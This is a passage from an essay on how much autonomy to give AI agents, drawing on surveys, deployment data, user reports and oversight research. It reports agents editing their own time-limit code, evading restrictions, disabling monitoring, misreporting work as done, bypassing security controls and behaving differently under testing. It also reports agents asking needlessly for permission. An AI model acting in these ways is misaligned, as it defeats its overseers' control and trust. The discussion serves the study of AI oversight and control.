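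People's preferences matter more when a task is reserved for a person because it is personal. If most people thought a condolence letter worthless unless the sender had written it, a letter written by an agent would comfort the recipient less. Valente puts ending an important relationship in his non-delegable core, even if the user consents to delegating it. But Lubars and Tan's respondents disagreed about breaking up with a partner more than about almost any other task in the personal version of the survey. The task received only about five answers, so the disagreement cannot refute Valente, but it casts doubt on any claim that the limit is obvious to everyone.

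A better survey would ask people to suppose that the agent never made a mistake. Wheeler and colleagues came fairly close by assuming in their question that the AI could do the whole task, and people chose to hand over all of it in only 15 per cent of answers. Even an objection to a perfect agent would not justify a limit on autonomy without a further reason. One developer in Choudhuri and colleagues' study did not want AI to write all the code because they enjoyed programming. That objection would still apply however much the software improved, but it does not entitle anyone else to code written by a person.

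## What deployed agents and their users show

Records of deployed agents show how much freedom users and companies give them in practice, whereas people who answer a survey only imagine delegating a task. Users' accounts show some of what goes wrong.

### How freely agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records of whole sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and on a sample of 998,481 separate actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

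By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but the user can switch to full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20 per cent of the time, compared with over 40 per cent for people who had reached 750 sessions. A fully auto-approved session is close to level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, except that the user can redirect the agent as well as stop it.

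Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic infers that people gradually stop approving each action and watch the work, stepping in when they need to. However, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes experienced users as not intervening much more often.

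In 32 per cent of interruptions, users wanted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't measure how often users stopped an action that would have done harm.

Agents inside companies often have less freedom. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of 306 people who build agents and interviews with 20 development teams, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results concern 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 systems with an answer on this point, 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent ran for fewer than five. (The abstract and a later version, *Characterizing Agents in Production*, have "at most 10", but the results section has "fewer than 10".) With 60 answers, the true figure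 for similar systems could be about 56 to 80 per cent, rather than 68. The respondents came largely from professional networks and events at Berkeley, so the figure for other companies' agents may fall outside that range.

Teams limited the number of steps because the problems were complex, the agents' plans varied unpredictably and long runs took too long. Sixteen of the 20 teams also fixed the order of the work. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It does each part on its own but can't change the order.

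A step count is a poor substitute for a risk class, because an agent could release a wire transfer on its second step or read 500 documents without changing anything. Some of the teams set limits closer to classes of action. One let its agent investigate software faults and write bug reports for engineers, but gave it no way to change the live system.

### What counts as a risky action

In Anthropic's sample of actions, 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved in some way. Claude, the company's own model, classified the actions. Anthropic's checks found that Claude sometimes labelled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share is probably below 73 per cent.

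The low share of irreversible actions, 0.8 per cent, is reassuring, but the share of tasks that include one could be much higher. If every task took 125 actions and only the last, an email, could not be undone, 0.8 per cent of actions would be irreversible but every task would include one. The sample also gives more weight to agents that take many small steps, particularly coding agents, and software engineering made up nearly half of it.

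People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users may assign more of the complex tasks. A complex task can carry little regret, since a compiler can be hard to write but easy to discard. But if companies set limits by regret, there would be no reason to expect human involvement to fall just because a task had more steps.

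Claude also rated groups of similar actions for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. Hsu and colleagues' classes of action would rank the trades well above retrieving the records, although their profile lists access to sensitive data separately. The low risk score for trading may be right if the trades were simulated, but Anthropic could not determine whether they were. Anthropic treats the scores as useful for comparing actions, not as precise measurements, so they would be a weak basis for a company's own risk classes.

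### Why granted autonomy is not a ceiling

Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang" in its records, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Only one in a thousand of Claude Code's turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic compares this with an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. It warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need for the task, not the time the model runs.

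Calling the gap an overhang raises another problem. An agent that succeeds half the time fails far more often than the 4.2 per cent that the cost-loss threshold allowed for the $200 client email. Whether someone should let it work alone depends on what its failures would cost. If dismissal decisions belong to a person, a manager who makes all of them without an agent leaves no permitted autonomy unused.

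The rise in auto-approval is also weak evidence that more autonomy is safe. People who reach 750 sessions found that the agent worked well enough to keep using, and many who had bad experiences will have left. Some of the increase may come from users changing a default they never liked. When a developer approves everything, the agent's mistakes may also harm colleagues or customers rather than the developer.

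Anthropic's best evidence about outcomes comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the models and the product improved over the same months, so we can't tell from these figures what would have happened if people had intervened less with the same agent. Claude also judged which sessions succeeded.

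Most companies in the production study could not have based a ceiling on regret. Only 39 per cent compared their agent with an alternative, such as existing software or a person doing the work, and 26 per cent thought there was no meaningful alternative. Mistakes can also take a long time to appear. The insurance agent's team learned of some only through financial losses or delays to patients' approvals. Without a comparison or a timely count of failures, a company knows neither L nor p, so a ceiling of ten steps may be only a cautious guess.

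### Failures that a risk class would and would not prevent

A risk class can prevent only failures in which an agent does something the class forbids. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) provide a way to check how many complaints describe such failures. They collected 163,487 posts about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight Reddit communities. They looked for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect, and excluded cases in which it was unable to do the work.

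A language model found such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted 6,623 instances into 23 categories. When the researchers compared its labels with human ones, it was nearly always right about the failures it reported but missed about a third. The table lists some of the categories. Its last column is an interpretation and assumes that someone has already assigned the actions to classes.

| Failure | Share of reports | Would a class ceiling have prevented it? |
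|---|---|---|
| Took a consequential action without asking | 4.2% | Yes, if software blocks the action until a person approves |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% | Yes, if the action is in a class that needs no approval |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% | Only if the extra work is in a more restricted class |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% | Not if the ceiling is just another instruction |
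| Reported work it had not done | 10.3% | No, and it can mislead the person who approves |
| Kept running without progress | 15.4% | No, this needs a limit on time or spending |
| Bypassed a security control | 1.3% | No, since the ceiling may depend on that control |

Ceilings most directly address two failures, asking too little and asking too much, which together account for only 5.4 per cent of the reports. The share of failures that ceilings would prevent may differ, because people choose what to post about and are unlikely to report a needless request for permission. The figures also ignore severity. An agent that runs for an hour without progress wastes some money, while one unapproved deletion might destroy a year's work.

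Mittal and colleagues did not treat the posts as a measure of how common each failure is. In July and August 2026, they asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had failed them, and only 36 could recall a specific delegation failure. Each user then read scenarios for five of the categories and reported whether they had experienced anything similar. Between 14 and 17 people judged each category, and the ranking of failures by how common they were among these users had almost no relation to the ranking on Reddit (a correlation of 0.03).

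The users rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. If they are right, that is a reason to block certain actions in advance, because a person who is only watching will tend to miss the most severe failures. It also makes the low figures for some categories hard to interpret. Only one person in 14 reported an agent exposing private information, but the others might not have noticed an exposure.

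Two of the reports show why a risk class needs other safeguards as well. In one, an agent said it had updated 15 files but had left one unchanged. Editing a file is an ordinary, reversible action, so most schemes would let an agent do it alone. The harm came from trusting the agent's report, and someone needed to check the files. In the other, an agent disclosed real customers' names and reservation times. Requiring approval for every reply could have caught this but would defeat the purpose of an automated booking service. It would be better to deny the agent access to bookings that the person it is talking to has no right to see.

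### Gates, records and requests

If a class calls for a person's involvement, the timing matters. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, studied posts about OpenClaw, the open-source agent that sent an email without a preview in *Assistant or Actor?*. They gathered 1,100,308 Reddit posts and comments from January to April 2026 and used a language model to select first-person accounts. The model then coded 73,093 of these for the human value at stake (such as autonomy or privacy), the part of the agent involved, and whether the agent had supported or undermined that value.

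Overall, users described the value as met in 54.6 per cent of the posts. The share was 67.7 per cent for posts about whether the agent had completed its task, 29.4 per cent for posts about the work of supervising the agent and 10.7 per cent for posts about exposure to risk. Part of this pattern comes from how Ma and colleagues defined the categories. Someone who writes about the burden of supervision or a threat to their data is already describing a problem, so a low score is almost guaranteed. Heavy users may also have written many of the posts.

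The posts are more useful for the three kinds of oversight that Ma and colleagues distinguish in them. A *gate* is a limit the user sets in advance, such as a rule that the agent sends no message without a person's approval. A *record* lets the user check the work afterwards. A *request* needs an answer while the agent is still working.

Users mostly accepted gates and records but complained about requests for permission. One person limited their involvement to a single gate on outgoing messages. Another complained that the agent kept asking for permission to do things they had already told it to do. A third ran the agent on a computer without a screen, where the approval prompts never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open to authorise each step by hand.

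The two categories overlap more than their names suggest, because a gate on outgoing email also produces a request each time the agent has a message to send. But the user chose that gate and knows when to expect its requests. Posts about approval points and other means of intervening were more positive than average, at 67.7 per cent. People seem to resent badly placed interruptions more than the power to approve. Class ceilings suit this preference, since someone decides beforehand which actions will wait for approval.

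Users made many of the decisions about risk when they installed OpenClaw. They chose which files, accounts and networks it could reach, and they mostly described risks from that access rather than damage the agent had done. One user wrote about giving the agent a phone number and a debit card. Requiring the user's approval for each purchase would limit the harm from the card, but so would keeping a small balance on it, and that limit would still work if the user stopped reading the requests.

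Other costs built up from actions too small to need approval. One user discovered that the agent was checking 48 times a day whether anything was scheduled, using an expensive model each time. Each check was harmless, so risk classes assigned to single actions would allow all of them, and the user needed a daily budget to limit the total.

### When the person in the loop cannot oversee

A person placed at the right point may still be unable to do anything useful there. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, written for the research institute Data & Society, criticises companies and policymakers for treating the user as the safety mechanism. It draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well coding agents carry out routine research tasks.

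Some researchers argue that a user who delegates to an agent hands over discretion as well as action, because the agent interprets the goal, makes a plan and chooses how to carry it out. Failures can arise at each stage. In the laboratory, agents sometimes appeared to complete a task but had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Someone who looked only at the final result could approve it without knowing how the agent had reached it.

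Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight. People need to know enough about what the system can and cannot do, observe enough of its actions, have meaningful control over its behaviour, and be able to intervene in time. Pause buttons and approval prompts provide only the ability to intervene, which itself depends on the other three conditions. A manager reviewing a proposed dismissal might have buttons to approve or reject it but no way to see which attendance records the agent had left out.

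Better agents do not necessarily make oversight easier. Passi and Singh think people become complacent with a very reliable agent. Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees likewise checked less when a system had been doing well. Users who lack the time and authority to oversee an agent may be blamed for failures they could do little to prevent, a position Elish calls the "moral crumple zone".

One response is to ask for approval only for actions that matter. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and its user has 40 minutes to review them. Reviewing every action would leave 2.4 seconds for each. If 0.8 per cent are irreversible and the user reviews only those, each gets five minutes, which is enough to read an email and check the recipient.

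Passi and Singh would probably accept much of this. They want deliberate points of friction where users can inspect or stop the work, but they recognise that reviewing every action would remove most of an agent's value. Anthropic likewise opposes rules requiring approval of every action, which it says would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. But Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and its evidence comes mainly from software, where people can test and compare code before releasing it. Watching and interrupting works less well for a payment or an email, because the user may see the action too late to stop it.

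Requiring fewer approvals gives reviewers more time for each one, but not more information. A reviewer who spends five minutes on a fraudulent invoice still can't tell from it who wrote the bank details. Selecting only irreversible actions for approval would also miss reversible ones that could do serious damage before anyone noticed, such as a change to the permissions on a company's files. The reply therefore works only if actions are selected for approval by regret and the reviewer has the evidence to judge them.

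Passi and Singh place much of the responsibility on the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them. They want builders to help users trace a result to the work that produced it and set limits before a run begins. They want deployers to give overseers time, training and authority, and to secure access to the records after an incident. These recommendations are sensible but cost money, and an organisation that cannot follow them for a task should count that against delegating it.

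### Enforcing the ceiling

An agent can exceed its limit even when a company has put each task in the right class. Passi and Singh describe an early example from The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Its developers had set a clear time limit on experiments, but the system had access to the code that imposed it. When some experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

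More recent incidents have involved systems outside the companies concerned. Pistillo and colleagues cite press reports from 2026 that OpenAI's agents had interfered with US government websites and that one had infiltrated an Australian government site. They also describe a case, disclosed by OpenAI in September 2026, in which an agent got around its restrictions and contacted an external chatbot. The company's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

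The monitoring in that case was fairly quick, but it didn't keep the agent within its limits. An agent that acted once every ten seconds could take 900 further actions in two and a half hours. If its ceiling required approval before it contacted anything outside the company, the first unapproved contact would have breached it, however soon a person noticed. Monitoring can reduce the damage after such a breach, but a limit on irreversible actions has to stop them before they take effect.

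Pistillo and colleagues note that companies' monitors generally block one action at a time, so the agent can keep looking for another way. A stricter monitor could suspend the agent after a few blocked attempts, but this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. For a high-regret class, those interruptions are probably justified, because several attempts to cross the boundary are evidence that the company has misjudged the agent.

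Zhang and Zhang's model of authority earned under a fixed ceiling assumes that every protected action passes through the monitor. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, which breaks that assumption. An agent that has done this should lose authority even if all its authorised work was excellent, because its good record no longer covers everything it did.

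### Which decisions AI companies keep for people

AI companies delegate an unusually large amount of work to agents. Pistillo and colleagues define "Handoff" as the process by which such a company passes AI research and development to its internal agents until no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any of it. They divide this process into handing over the work, its review, and the decisions.

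At Anthropic, agents wrote more than 90 per cent of the code that the company added to its main codebase. The company is also handing over review, and people see very little of what the agents do. Automated monitors on its most-used internal platform flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors check for harmful behaviour after the fact, so these figures don't show how much of the agents' work people approve.

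Decisions are the least automated part of the work. People still set the broad direction of research, and senior staff or committees still decide whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues expect pressure to hand these decisions to AI. Anthropic has reported that Claude's sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input, so each decision a company hands over saves more time than the last.

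It remains unclear which decisions the companies would keep for people however capable the agents became. Anthropic is considering a requirement for human approval of "certain decisions" but has not announced which ones. Pistillo and colleagues suggest what a list might include:

- approving an expensive training run or scaling up an experiment
- deploying a model, inside the company or to the public
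- weakening the oversight of AI agents
- delaying or pausing development because of a risk assessment
- retiring or replacing a model

They call these decisions non-delegable, but most of their reasons concern error and harm. They worry that an agent with hidden aims could approve an unsafe successor, and that the public would suffer. That worry would disappear if the agent were certain to decide correctly and had no such aims, so by the test of the perfect agent, this limit is based on regret.

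A ceiling on autonomy that depends on the agent's record may still have to stay in place as firmly as one on a non-delegable task. A good record normally justifies giving an agent more autonomy, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Standard evaluations have also failed to distinguish ordinary models from one deliberately trained to be misaligned. If a trustworthy agent and an untrustworthy one would produce the same record, the record can't justify a higher ceiling, however long it is. Better tests could change that, but they wouldn't affect a dismissed employee's claim to have a human make the decision.

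Pistillo and colleagues propose three ways to check whether companies reserve these decisions for people. A company would publish its list of reserved decisions or disclose it to government. It would report every case in which an agent made one of those decisions anyway. It would also report how many planted flawed proposals the responsible people rejected in the test described earlier.

The list is the easiest to produce and to satisfy on paper. A company could reserve the final signature on a release for a person while agents chose the tests, ran them and wrote the recommendation. People in the trial also formally made the choice themselves, but they chose the option their agent secretly favoured 86 per cent of the time. Reports of breaches can be incomplete, because a company can report only the breaches it detects.

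Planting flawed proposals tests the human decision more directly, but the company should also record how often people reject sound ones. Someone who rejected half of all proposals at random would catch half of the flawed ones without exercising any judgement. If people rejected 80 per cent of the flawed proposals and 5 per cent of the sound ones, they would clearly be distinguishing between them. Large training runs and public releases are rare, so a company may need years, or realistic exercises based on past decisions, to collect enough cases.

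Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve. That average could describe about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or every task in about a quarter of the projects, so it can hide decisions that people have already given up. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to identify any line of research in which agents lead every task, and to disclose how much computing power agents can assign to experiments without permission. An agent with a large enough allowance could in effect choose the direction of research, even if a person still approved each major training run.
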